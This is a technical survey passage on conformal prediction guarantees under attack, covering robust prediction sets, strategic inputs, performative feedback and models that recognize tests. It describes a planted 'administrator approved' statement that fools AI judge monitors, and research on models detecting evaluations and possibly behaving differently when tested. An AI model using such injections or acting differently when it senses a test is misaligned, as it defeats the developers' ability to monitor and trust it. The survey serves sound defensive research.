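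The proof takes two lines. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true label of the original input has a score of at most 0.40. No permitted alteration can lift that score above 0.50, so the set for the altered input still contains the true label. In general, if the score moves by at most $L$ per unit of distance and $q$ is the ordinary threshold, the robust set is

$$C_r(\tilde x)=\{y:\ s(\tilde x,y)\le q+Lr\}.$$

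The calibration tests stay unaltered. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same argument where the score changes because a machine's control policy has changed, so the argument does not depend on why the score changes. It also works for each calibration set separately, so a developer who wants 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence can add 0.10 to the 961st smallest of 999 scores.

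However, the set now also includes wrong labels with scores between 0.40 and 0.50. If the score could change by 20 per unit of input change instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 1.40, and for scores between 0 and 1 the set would always contain every label. Most researchers therefore look for scores that provably change slowly as the input changes.

Someone who prefers small sets can leave the threshold at 0.40 and calculate how far coverage might fall. An attacker can only push out true labels with original scores above 0.30, so if 82 per cent of inputs score at most 0.30, coverage under attack is at least 82 per cent. Gendler and colleagues estimated this share from the calibration scores. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found that this step contains a mistake resembling overfitting, because the same scores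 had already set the threshold. They instead estimate the share on separate graded inputs and give a bound that holds for all values of $r$ at once. The mistake does not affect the sets with a raised threshold.

### Ways to bound how far a score moves

Gendler and colleagues used *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the scores. Two inputs that are close together have noisy copies that largely overlap, so their averages cannot differ much, whatever the network does. For a score between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise $v$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed score is

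$$\tilde s(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}\big(E[s(x+v,y)]\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. This score moves by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, so the threshold rises by $r/\sigma$. With $\sigma=2r$, the setting they recommend, the rise is 0.5. On the original scale, a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.60.

The table shows coverage under attack for a target of 90 per cent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

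| Images | Limit on the change | Ordinary score | Smoothed score, threshold not raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 27.27% | 86.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 29.24% | 87.10% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 38.02% | 88.12% |

Raising the threshold brought coverage slightly above 90 per cent on all three collections and made the prediction sets larger. Most of the recovery in coverage had already come from smoothing and from training the classifier on noisy images.

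In practice nobody can calculate the average in the formula exactly. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each image, or 64 for ImageNet, but did not account for the estimation error, so their proof does not quite cover the sets they computed. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrects for this error, but *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the corrected method often returns every label. The latter paper replaces the noisy copies with a verifier, which is software that proves limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Verifiers scale badly with network size, and Massena and colleagues could not apply this method to ImageNet.

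Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, made smoothing much cheaper by counting instead of averaging. For each label, they count the share of noisy copies on which the label fits well enough, by a fixed standard. Suppose ordinary calibration accepts a label when this share is at least 60 per cent. An alteration of size $r$ can reduce a share of 60 per cent to no less than

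$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.60)-r/\sigma\big),$$

which is about 40 per cent for $r=0.125$ and $\sigma=0.25$. The robust version therefore accepts a label when the share is at least 40 per cent. This bound depends on the share but not on the input, so the developer calculates it once, whereas earlier methods needed a separate certificate for each calibration or test input. Counts also allow tighter corrections for the limited number of copies.

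On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies of each input were enough to produce small prediction sets. CAS, the best earlier smoothing method, produced much larger sets when it used fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, CAS returned every label at a coverage target of 90 per cent even with 2,000 copies, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski had to lower the target to 85 per cent to compare the two methods. Running a large language model even 150 times for each input would take a lot of computation.

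Massena and colleagues avoid noise by building a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further than its input. They compute the score by passing the network's output for a label through an S-shaped function with a "temperature" $T$. The score then changes by at most $1/(4T)$ per unit of distance the input moves, so a temperature of 0.125 gives the constant of 2 in the worked case. A lower temperature separates good labels from bad ones more sharply, but also lets an attacker move the score further.

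With a limit of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90 per cent on ImageNet, their sets contained 111 labels on average and had coverage of 97.4 per cent. CAS, run on a different network with 1,024 noisy copies, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for their method. A set of 111 labels is still hard to use, and the limit is less than a tenth of the one in Gendler and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. The method also requires a network whose Lipschitz constant can be calculated. Massena and colleagues note that attention-based networks, including today's language models, are not Lipschitz in general.

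When the attacker can change only certain features, the developer can leave those features out of the score. For example, if attackers can alter only the capitalization of a prompt, a score computed from the lowercased text does not change, so the threshold can stay the same. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses this approach to detect attacks on computer networks and obtains an exact guarantee, whereas the other methods only bound the attack's effect.

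An attacker can also target the size of the prediction set instead of its coverage. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) search within the limit for the change that adds the most labels to the set, without needing to know the threshold. The robust guarantee does not prevent this. If a developer sends every prompt whose set includes "harmful" to a human reviewer, an attacker could use such changes to overwhelm the reviewers. Bao and colleagues defend against the attack by training the classifier on images altered in this way.

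### When the alteration changes the outcome

In the robust guarantee, $Y_{n+1}$ is the outcome for the original input, so the guarantee is useful only if the altered input has the same outcome. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an invisible change to its pixels. A few typos usually don't change whether a request is harmful, but limiting the number of edits does not ensure this. Deleting "not" from "Which cleaning products should I not mix?" turns a safety question into a request for products to mix. A developer who predicts harmfulness therefore has to limit the attacker to changes that preserve the meaning.

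The assumption fails when the outcome is the model's own behaviour. Suppose a developer predicts whether the model will refuse, and the raised threshold is 0.50. The label "refuses" scores 0.30 for the original prompt and 0.38 for the altered one, so the prediction set still contains it. The model then answers the altered prompt. The guarantee still holds, because it covers how the model would have responded to the original prompt, but the developer wanted to predict its response to the altered one.

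To bound behaviour, the developer has to score each test by the worst output that any permitted alteration can produce. Let $W_i$ be the highest harm grade over all permitted versions of prompt $i$, and let the upper limit be the $k$-th smallest $W_i$. The same rule turns each original prompt into its $W_i$, so the values are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. For any permitted alteration of the new prompt, the output's grade is at most $W_{n+1}$, which does not exceed the upper limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The argument does not assume that the outcome stays the same.

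For a filter, the loss on a test is likewise 1 if some permitted version of the prompt both makes the model fail and gets its output past the filter. Suppose the model fails on 29 of the 1,000 prompts in the running example as written, and a search over rewordings raises this to 80. To keep released failures to 5 per cent, the filter may let failures through for at most 49 of these 80 prompts. It must stop every failing version of the other 31.

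The difficulty is finding the worst version. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the attacker may change one letter, a prompt of 200 letters has 5,000 altered versions, and a developer could grade them all. If the attacker may change two letters, there are about 12.4 million. Any realistic search will miss some failures, and the guarantee then covers only failures that the same search would find on the new prompt. If 200 of the prompts have a failing version but the search found only 80 of them, the filter might release failures for as many as 169 prompts, or 17 per cent.

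For classifiers, a proof can replace the search. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) predict whether an alteration can flip the classifier's own label, which is a property of the model. For each calibration input, they run a smoothing certificate, which takes a lot of computation and either proves that no permitted change flips the label or is inconclusive. They count every input without a proof as a possible flip. They then use a much faster check, based on the classifier's confidence for one noisy copy of the input, and set its cutoff so that on average at most 5 per cent of future inputs pass even though a permitted change can flip their label.

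On ImageNet with a limit of 0.14, the full certificate approved 70.1 per cent of images and needed 2,000 runs of the classifier per image. The quick check approved 56.1 per cent with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. It wrongly approved 2.29 per cent, less than half the maximum set by the guarantee. The guarantee is loose partly because the proof multiplies the worst case for flipping the label by the worst case for passing the check, although an attacker needs a single alteration that does both.

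These certificates apply to a single label, not to the harm grade of a long answer, so developers of language models usually have to rely on a search.

### Calibrating on attacked tests

A developer who knows how the attacker works can run the attack on every calibration prompt, grade the outputs and calibrate as usual, without bounding anything. If the attacker uses the same procedure on the new prompt, all $n+1$ altered prompts are exchangeable, because the same rule produced each from exchangeable originals. The standard guarantee then holds even when the outcome is the model's behaviour. The procedures must match in every respect that matters, including the amount of computation, and the attacker must not tune the attack to the calibration results.

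Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on images. Their attack uses one calculation to find which way to push each pixel value, and can move each value by up to a fixed amount. The table gives results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with calibration on attacks of size 8/255 and a coverage target of 90 per cent.

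| Training images | Coverage, attack of 2/255 | Coverage, attack of 8/255 | Coverage, attack of 14/255 | Labels per set at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| Attacked at 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| Attacked at 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |

When the calibration and deployment attacks matched, coverage was close to the target for all three models. But for the model trained on unaltered images, the prediction sets had to include about eight of the ten labels. The sets were informative only when the model was trained on attacked images.

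Under Qian and Xing's theory, weaker attacks should leave coverage higher, but in the bottom row the weakest attack reduced it to 70.7 per cent. Perhaps this model had learned to handle changes of about the size used in training. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that calibrating on a strong attack will maintain coverage under weaker ones.

A developer who expects one of several attacks can calibrate on each and use the highest threshold, which is valid for whichever of them the attacker uses. If the attacker tries all of them on each prompt and keeps the most successful, the developer has to do the same with every test.

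Qian and Xing also report that Gendler and colleagues' method lost coverage on CIFAR-100 under an attack of size 8/255. This need not contradict the guarantee, because changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74 by Gendler and colleagues' measure, about 14 times the limit in their CIFAR experiments.

### Limits for text and for activations

For text, the natural limit is the number of tokens an attacker can insert, delete or replace. Unlike distances between images, such limits can differ between the original-to-altered direction and the reverse. If the attacker can insert three tokens, a developer who sees the altered prompt has to consider every prompt obtained by deleting three. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so smoothing methods for text edit tokens at random.

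Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The full certificate proved the label stable for 89.3 per cent of items when the attacker could insert one token, 38.8 per cent with four insertions and 14.6 per cent with five. The check that needs less compute approved 70.7, 10.3 and 4.5 per cent at the same limits. An attacker who plants a single sentence in a prompt usually inserts many more than five tokens.

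A developer whose score comes from activations might prefer to state the limit as a distance between activation vectors. The change in a linear probe's score is then easy to bound, because it is at most that distance times the length of the probe's weight vector. But attackers edit text, not activations, so the developer also has to show that the permitted edits keep the activations within the limit.

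There is no reason to expect that a small edit to a prompt will move the network's activations only slightly. Each token enters the network as a vector from a fixed list, so replacing a token makes a discrete jump, which later layers can enlarge. The number of prompts of any given length is finite, so there is a largest possible movement, but calculating it would mean running more prompts than anyone can. In David and colleagues' measurements, replacing a final question mark with a slash moved the last token's activations about three quarters as far as switching to a different prompt. A limit wide enough to allow that one-character edit would therefore be too wide to be very useful.

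### When the attacker alters what a monitor reads

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) measures the effect of an attack by the monitor's mistakes instead of its score. An AI agent proposes actions, such as sending an email. The monitor is a second model, called the judge, which reads a text about each action and blocks actions that seem to violate a policy. The attacker may change the text by up to $\rho$ tokens. Ray calls this text the judge's "representation", but the term does not refer to activations here.

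Let $\bar\eta(\rho)$ be the largest amount by which such changes can raise the probability that the judge misses a violation, at any threshold. If the developer calibrates the judge on unaltered violations so that a task of $H$ steps is unsafe with probability at most $\delta$, then under attack

$$P(\text{unsafe})\le \delta+H\,\bar\eta(\rho).$$

With a target of 5 per cent, ten steps and a margin $\bar\eta$ of 0.2 percentage points, the bound is 7 per cent. The developer can bring it back to 5 per cent by calibrating each step at $\delta/H-\bar\eta$, which is 0.3 per cent instead of 0.5. That requires at least 333 violations in the calibration set instead of 199, and the judge will block more harmless actions.

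The result requires that the attack not change the action or its correct label, and that the violations in the tests be exchangeable with those in deployment. The stricter calibration also requires a verified upper bound of less than $\delta/H$ on the margin. Trying attacks cannot establish this bound, because each attack shows only that the margin is at least as large as the damage it did.

Ray's experiment suggests that the margin is often large. Adding one fixed 16-token statement that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. These estimates come from only 35 violations and a single threshold. The increase could be smaller at the stricter thresholds that calibration tends to choose, but the formula uses the largest increase at any threshold. If the estimates are right, none of the eight judges could meet the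 condition for a target below 20 per cent per step.

The requirement that the action stay the same is also doubtful in practice, because text planted in a web page or an email usually reaches the agent as well as the judge and may change what the agent proposes. If the action stays the same, the developer can reduce the margin to zero by showing the judge only the user's request and the proposed action, since the planted text never reaches it. But the judge would also lack the rest of the page or email, including any facts that show whether the action is appropriate.

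## Inputs chosen in response to the tests or to the guarantee

The methods for altered prompts still assume that the original prompt is drawn at random from the tested traffic. Someone who can choose the prompt can therefore defeat a guarantee that holds only on average, without altering the prompt.

Suppose the developer's limit fails for exactly 5 per cent of the traffic. A person draws 20 independent prompts from that traffic, runs each one and keeps the worst output. The limit holds for all 20 outputs with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, so the person has about a 64 per cent chance of finding a failure. The table gives the same calculation, $1-(1-\alpha)^m$, for other error rates $\alpha$ and numbers of tries $m$.

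| Error rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The guarantee is still true, because on average one output in 20 exceeds the limit, but it doesn't apply to the output that the person keeps. Random draws are also a poor way to look for failures. In the running example, the model fails on one B prompt in five, so 20 B prompts produce at least one failure 98.8 per cent of the time.

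A developer who knows the number of tries can allow for them. For 20 tries, the developer can sort 1,000 tests at random into 50 batches of 20 and score each batch by its worst grade, which gives 50 exchangeable scores. The worst grade among 20 new random outputs exceeds the 49th smallest of these scores at most 5 per cent of the time. An error rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 batches, each as large as the number of tries, so 20 tries require 380 tests and 1,000 tries require 19,000.

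### A limit on how much anyone can choose

Even when inputs are selected, the error rate is at most $M\alpha$ if no input is more than $M$ times as common in deployment as in testing.

To prove this, take one calibration set and the limit it gives. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the output for input $x$ exceeds the limit, and let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of inputs in testing and deployment. Since $q(x)\le M\,p(x)$ for every input,

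$$\int q(x)\,e(x)\,dx\ \le\ M\int p(x)\,e(x)\,dx.$$

The integral on the right is the error rate for the tested mix of inputs, which is at most $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets.

The inequality holds for each calibration set separately, so it still holds if the person choosing the inputs has seen every test result and the limit. The proof requires independent draws and a fixed distribution of outcomes for each input. $M$ must also be an upper bound on the ratio whatever the test results are.

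Someone who sends only B prompts makes them 10 times as common as in testing. The prediction "pass" was wrong for 2.9 per cent of the tested traffic, so the bound is 29 per cent, while the true figure is 20 per cent. The two would be equal if every failure came from a B prompt. If someone keeps the worst of 20 random prompts, $M$ is 20, because the kept prompt is one of 20 draws from the tested distribution. The bound is then 100 per cent, which is useless. For the worst of three prompts, the bound is 15 per cent, close to the true 14.3 per cent.

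If the developer can enforce a value of $M$, calibrating at the error rate $\alpha/M$ restores the guarantee. Suppose an attacker can only choose which of four ordinary customer requests the model answers. Then $M$ is 4, and a 5 per cent error rate requires calibrating at 1.25 per cent, which takes at least 79 tests.

No finite $M$ holds when people can choose any input. If someone sends only a prompt that makes up one millionth of the traffic, that prompt becomes a million times as common, and a prompt that could never have appeared in testing has an infinite ratio. The developer can't say anything useful about freely chosen inputs without knowing something about how people choose them.

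### Correcting for a known selection rule

The most favourable case is when the developer knows exactly how the test results lead to the new input. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study a protein engineer who measures some proteins, trains a model on the measurements and uses it to propose a new protein that should be better than all of them. They call the resulting shift *feedback covariate shift*. The test results determine the distribution of the new input, but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same, because a property such as brightness does not depend on why somebody made the protein.

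Ordinary weighted conformal prediction doesn't quite fit, since it assumes that the new input is independent of the tests. Fannjiang and colleagues correct the weights. Let $\tilde p_D(x)$ be the density with which the rule picks input $x$ after seeing the data $D$. The ratio they need is

$$v(x;D)=\frac{\tilde p_D(x)}{p(x)}.$$

1. Guess an outcome $y$ for the new input and add the pair to the tests.
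2. For each of the $n+1$ points, pretend that the rule saw the other $n$ and picked this one. The ratio $v$ for that case is the point's weight.
3. Score each point against the other $n$, for example by how far its outcome lies from the forecast of a model trained on them.
4. Accept $y$ if the new point's score is at or below the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile of all the scores.
5. Repeat for other outcomes. The prediction set contains every $y$ that passes.

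The proof again depends on how likely each of the $n+1$ points is to be the new one. If point $i$ is new, the rule picked its input using the other $n$ points, so the probability density of the whole collection is the density of drawing all the points in testing, multiplied by $v(x_i;D_{-i})$, where $D_{-i}$ is the collection without point $i$. The probability that point $i$ is the new one is therefore proportional to its weight. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any number of tests, provided that the rule only picks inputs that testing could have produced.

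Suppose an attacker reads the developer's test results and sends a random prompt of whichever kind failed more often. B prompts failed 20 times in 100 and A prompts 9 times in 900, so replacing a single test cannot change which kind the attacker picks. Each A test gets weight 0 and each B test weight 10, which is equivalent to calibrating on the B tests alone. Suppose instead that the attacker resends one of the 29 failed prompts at random, and that no prompt occurs twice in the tests. When the developer guesses "fail" for the new output, only the new prompt and the failed test it copies get any weight. The method therefore cannot rule out a failure, which is correct.

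Recomputing the weights for every guess is computationally expensive. A developer with plenty of data can avoid this by letting the selection rule use one part of the tests and calibrating on the rest. The new input is then independent of the calibration set, and the ordinary density-ratio weights are correct.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions, with two options at each. Other researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations, so the true brightness of any proposed protein was known, apart from measurement noise. The selection rule picked each protein with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{predicted brightness}}$. With $\lambda=6$, a protein is about 20 times as likely to be picked as one with a predicted brightness 0.5 lower. For the blue proteins, coverage stayed near the 90 per cent target and never exceeded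 92.4 per cent. But with 96 measured proteins and strong selection, many of the intervals spanned the entire range of brightness.

In a second experiment, on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, they split the data and calibrated on 10,000 measured sequences. Coverage was again very close to 90 per cent. At the strongest setting, more than 17 per cent of the chosen sequences had an infinite prediction set, because the rule was choosing sequences too far from the tested ones.

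The engineer wrote the rule, an advantage few developers have. A developer could use the method for an automated red team whose prompt probabilities they can calculate, but an outside attacker will not supply those probabilities.

### Planning for a set of possible responses

A developer who doesn't know the rule may still be able to list the changes people could make to their inputs. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) covers people who know how a system scores inputs and change their own to get a better result. For example, a spammer rewrites an email until the filter's prediction set no longer contains "spam".

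The developer first specifies a set $\mathcal D$ of possible responses. Each response $\Delta$ turns an original input $X$ into an altered one, $\Delta(X)$, possibly at random, and the set normally includes doing nothing. The score of each test is then the worst that any response could produce:

$$S_i=\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}\ s\big(\Delta(X_i),Y_i\big).$$

The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest $S_i$, with the usual $k$, then

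$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(\Delta(X_{n+1}))\ \text{for every}\ \Delta\in\mathcal D\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The proof is the usual rank argument, applied to the worst-case scores.

Suppose the score is one minus the probability that the filter assigns to the true label. A spam email that the filter rates as 90 per cent likely to be spam has a score of 0.1. If the spammer's best rewriting would lower that probability to 30 per cent, the calibration uses a score of 0.7 for the email instead.

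This is the worst-version calibration that protects against altered prompts, but $\mathcal D$ describes how people behave instead of setting a distance. Csillag and colleagues suggest several ways to construct $\mathcal D$. In economic models, a person picks the alteration whose benefit most exceeds its cost, and varying the cost gives a range from no effort to full effort. The developer can also simulate a person who repeatedly tries a few small changes and keeps the best, or use language models to play the people.

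$Y$ is the outcome for the original input, as it is with robust sets for images, so the theorem is better suited to claims about whether a request is harmful than to claims about what the model does with the request.

Csillag and colleagues compared their method with ordinary calibration on three datasets, in which students hide signs that they may drop out of university, spammers disguise their emails, and online sellers try to make the system predict more revenue. The table gives coverage under the cost-benefit responses, with a target of 90 per cent. The retrained models were trained on data that people had already altered in response to earlier versions.

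| Data | Model | Ordinary calibration | Strategic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | plain | 57% | 90% |
| Students | retrained | 76% | 91% |
| Spam | plain | 15% | 91% |
| Spam | retrained | 40% | 90% |
| Sellers | plain | 44% | 89% |
| Sellers | retrained | 64% | 89% |

The improvement for the plain spam filter is less useful than it looks, because its prediction sets grew by an average of 1.06 labels. There are only two labels, so many of the new sets must have contained both "spam" and "not spam". The retrained filter's sets grew by 0.38 labels on average. Retraining made the sets informative, much as training on attacked images did for image classifiers.

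#### When the developer misjudges the response

If people really respond in some way $\Delta^*$ that is not on the list, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between $\Delta^*$ and the closest listed response, averaged over inputs:

$$P\big(Y\in C(\Delta^*(X))\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}E\big[d_{TV}\big(\Delta(X),\Delta^*(X)\big)\big].$$

If a simulated spammer behaves exactly like real spammers for nine emails in ten and completely differently for the tenth, the guarantee drops from 90 to 80 per cent.

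If the simulation predicts one fixed rewriting of an email and the spammer writes another, the distance is 1, even if both versions fool the filter equally well. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend random responses, whose distributions can overlap. This helps with a table of numbers, but two simulations of how people rewrite an email will seldom produce the same text. For free text, the bound will therefore usually give no guarantee, even though the real loss could be much smaller.

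In experiments on the student data, the guarantee held when the developer prepared for more search steps than people used. It usually failed when the developer prepared for too few, unless the search had already gone far enough that further steps made little difference.

The theorem also assumes that people's responses do not depend on the threshold, though they may depend on the score in any way. A real spammer can break this assumption by sending test emails to find the threshold and stopping as soon as one gets through. Csillag and colleagues answer that the developer can add to $\mathcal D$ the responses people would make to every possible threshold, so that it includes their response to the actual one. If $\mathcal D$ already includes everything a person could do to an input, knowing the threshold gives that person no further advantage. In practice, as with altered prompts, no search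 covers everything, and the guarantee still does not cover people who choose the original input.

### Retraining until the inputs settle

A developer can also deploy the system, see how people react, retrain it on the new data and repeat, instead of preparing for the worst response. Machine learning researchers call predictions *performative* if they change what they predict. If the process converges, it reaches an *equilibrium*, where the system is the best one for the data its own deployment produces. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when a conformal limit can hold at such an equilibrium.

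Let $D(f)$ be the distribution of inputs and outcomes when the developer deploys predictor $f$. Both may change, which is more general than covariate shift. The *sensitivity* $L$ caps how strongly the data react to a change in the predictor:

$$d_{TV}\big(D(f),D(g)\big)\ \le\ L\times\text{distance}(f,g).$$

Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate this with a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is above a cutoff. Suppose receiving a loan changes a person's chance of default by 10 percentage points, and the density of applicants' scores is at most 4. If the bank moves the cutoff by 0.05, at most 20 per cent of applicants get a different decision, and the distribution of outcomes changes by at most 0.02. The sensitivity is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.

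Sensitivity is higher when people can easily manipulate their inputs. In another example, applicants alter their features to gain approval, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Halving this cost makes everyone change their features twice as much, which doubles the sensitivity.

#### Why a sensitivity of 1 is the boundary

If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and an informative prediction set in every such environment, however many samples it uses. The proof uses two imaginary environments, each with one input, two outcomes (0 and 1) and a predictor that outputs a probability $\theta$ for outcome 1. Deploying $\theta$ makes the true probability $\theta + \varepsilon$ in one environment and $\theta - \varepsilon$ in the other, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive.

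For any deployed $\theta$, the two worlds differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, $n$ samples are not enough to tell them apart reliably. But in each world, every round of retraining moves $\theta$ further in the same direction, until outcome 1 is almost certain in one world and outcome 0 is almost certain in the other. The only informative set that works in one world fails in the other, so a cautious method has to return both outcomes.

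The theorem means that collecting more data cannot solve the problem in general, though a valid limit may still be possible in a particular environment that the developer knows more about. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend reducing the sensitivity itself by limiting how strongly the predictor affects decisions.

When $L$ is below 1, the feedback still amplifies errors. A small difference $\delta$ in how people behave shifts the predictor, which shifts the data by $L\delta$, then $L^2\delta$ and so on. The total is

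$$\delta(1+L+L^2+\cdots)=\frac{\delta}{1-L}.$$

At a sensitivity of $L=0.9$, an error of 1 percentage point becomes 10. Reducing a statistical error by a factor of 10 takes about 100 times as much data, so the data needed grows as $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 times as much at a sensitivity of 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. These factors leave out constants and logarithms and assume that the training problem is mathematically well behaved. Without that assumption, the proven requirement grows as $1/(1-L)^3$, or 1,000 times at 0.9.

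In simulations with sensitivities $L$ up to 0.7, bringing the excess error below 2 percentage points took roughly $107/(1-L)^2+97$ samples. This supports the predicted growth, although the constant 97 makes the total grow proportionally more slowly than the first term alone. The formula gives about 204 samples with no feedback and 525 at a sensitivity of 0.5, or 2.6 times as many.

The developer deploys and retrains the predictor for several rounds, discards the early versions, averages the later ones, deploys the average and calibrates it on fresh graded data. If the final predictor is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the equilibrium, coverage there is at least $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$. With a sensitivity of $L = 0.5$ and a distance of $\varepsilon = 0.04$, coverage falls below $1-\alpha$ by at most 2 percentage points.

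#### The credit-scoring experiment

Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated applicants manipulating their features in real records from a public credit-scoring competition. The coverage of an ordinary conformal method, calibrated on the records before manipulation, fell well below its 90 per cent target as the manipulation grew stronger. The retrained method's coverage stayed close to the target, but its intervals were clearly wider.

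The ordinary method had only old data, while the new one had a retrained predictor and fresh calibration data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. Recalibrating the old predictor on fresh data might have been enough. The researchers also programmed the applicants' behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how sensitive real applicants are.

The assumptions look doubtful for people who attack a language model. Blocking one type of prompt may make all the attackers switch to another, which would be a large reaction to a small change. Attackers who keep searching for new failures may also never settle at an equilibrium. The theory seems better suited to large populations with stable aims, such as borrowers, than to a few persistent attackers.

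### Models that recognize tests

The model itself can also respond to the test. Suppose every test prompt contains some sign that it is a test, such as an implausible company name, and the model behaves well whenever it notices one. If the model has no failures in 1,000 such tests, that bounds its failure rate at 0.3 per cent on prompts with such a sign, but gives no bound for prompts without one.

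The covariate shift assumption still holds here for a frozen model, because the sign is part of the input. But overlap fails, because every test prompt had the sign. A developer who computes weights only from a prompt's kind will miss this, because the tests include plenty of A and B prompts.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the interaction was part of a test suite. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because a set that works well for one can work badly for another.

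The measure was the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

These figures imply that the two groups overlap, but poorly. If a model's ratings of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, reweighting 1,000 tests to match deployment on that rating would leave an effective sample size of about 370 at 0.76 and about 50 at 0.89. The deployment transcripts came from public collections, so a provider's own traffic might be easier or harder to distinguish from tests.

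The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, but a model that can won't necessarily behave differently during one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning that they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Overlap fails whether or not the model behaves differently in tests, but the failure affects the limit only if it does.

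A developer cannot settle the question by searching the outputs for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the activations of at least one layer distinguished benchmark prompts from real user prompts better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the same measure. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested. The prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely than the others to produce a remark about testing. Anthropic likewise reports that its later model Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words.

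Activations are not a safe substitute for such remarks, because a model's activations can be made to look ordinary while its behaviour is not.

The most direct remedy is to draw the tests from real traffic and run them under the same settings, because such tests cannot contain any sign that is absent from deployment. Replaying old conversations only approximates this. Li and colleagues examined a proposal to remove the last messages from real conversations and let the model under test write new ones. Even after the model under test had replaced up to nine messages, the identity of the model that wrote the original conversation still explained 8 to 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.

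## Keeping a guarantee during deployment by checking some inputs

A developer can also keep testing after release by grading real traffic as it arrives and correcting the limit when it fails too often. This allows a guarantee for any sequence of inputs, no matter who chose them. The guarantee bounds the share of errors over a long run, but it doesn't give the probability of an error on the next input.

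### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the first such method, known as ACI. It runs split conformal prediction with a working error rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after every output:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if output $t$ exceeded its limit and 0 if not. The step size $\gamma$ is 0.005 in their experiments. The table shows five outputs with a target of 5 per cent and 999 calibration tests.

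| Output | Working rate | Limit | Result | Change in rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000% | 950th smallest grade | within limit | +0.025 |
| 2 | 5.025% | 950th | above limit | −0.475 |
| 3 | 4.550% | 955th | above limit | −0.475 |
| 4 | 4.075% | 960th | within limit | +0.025 |
| 5 | 4.100% | 959th | | |

One error lowers the rate as much as 19 successes raise it, so the rate holds steady when one output in 20 fails.

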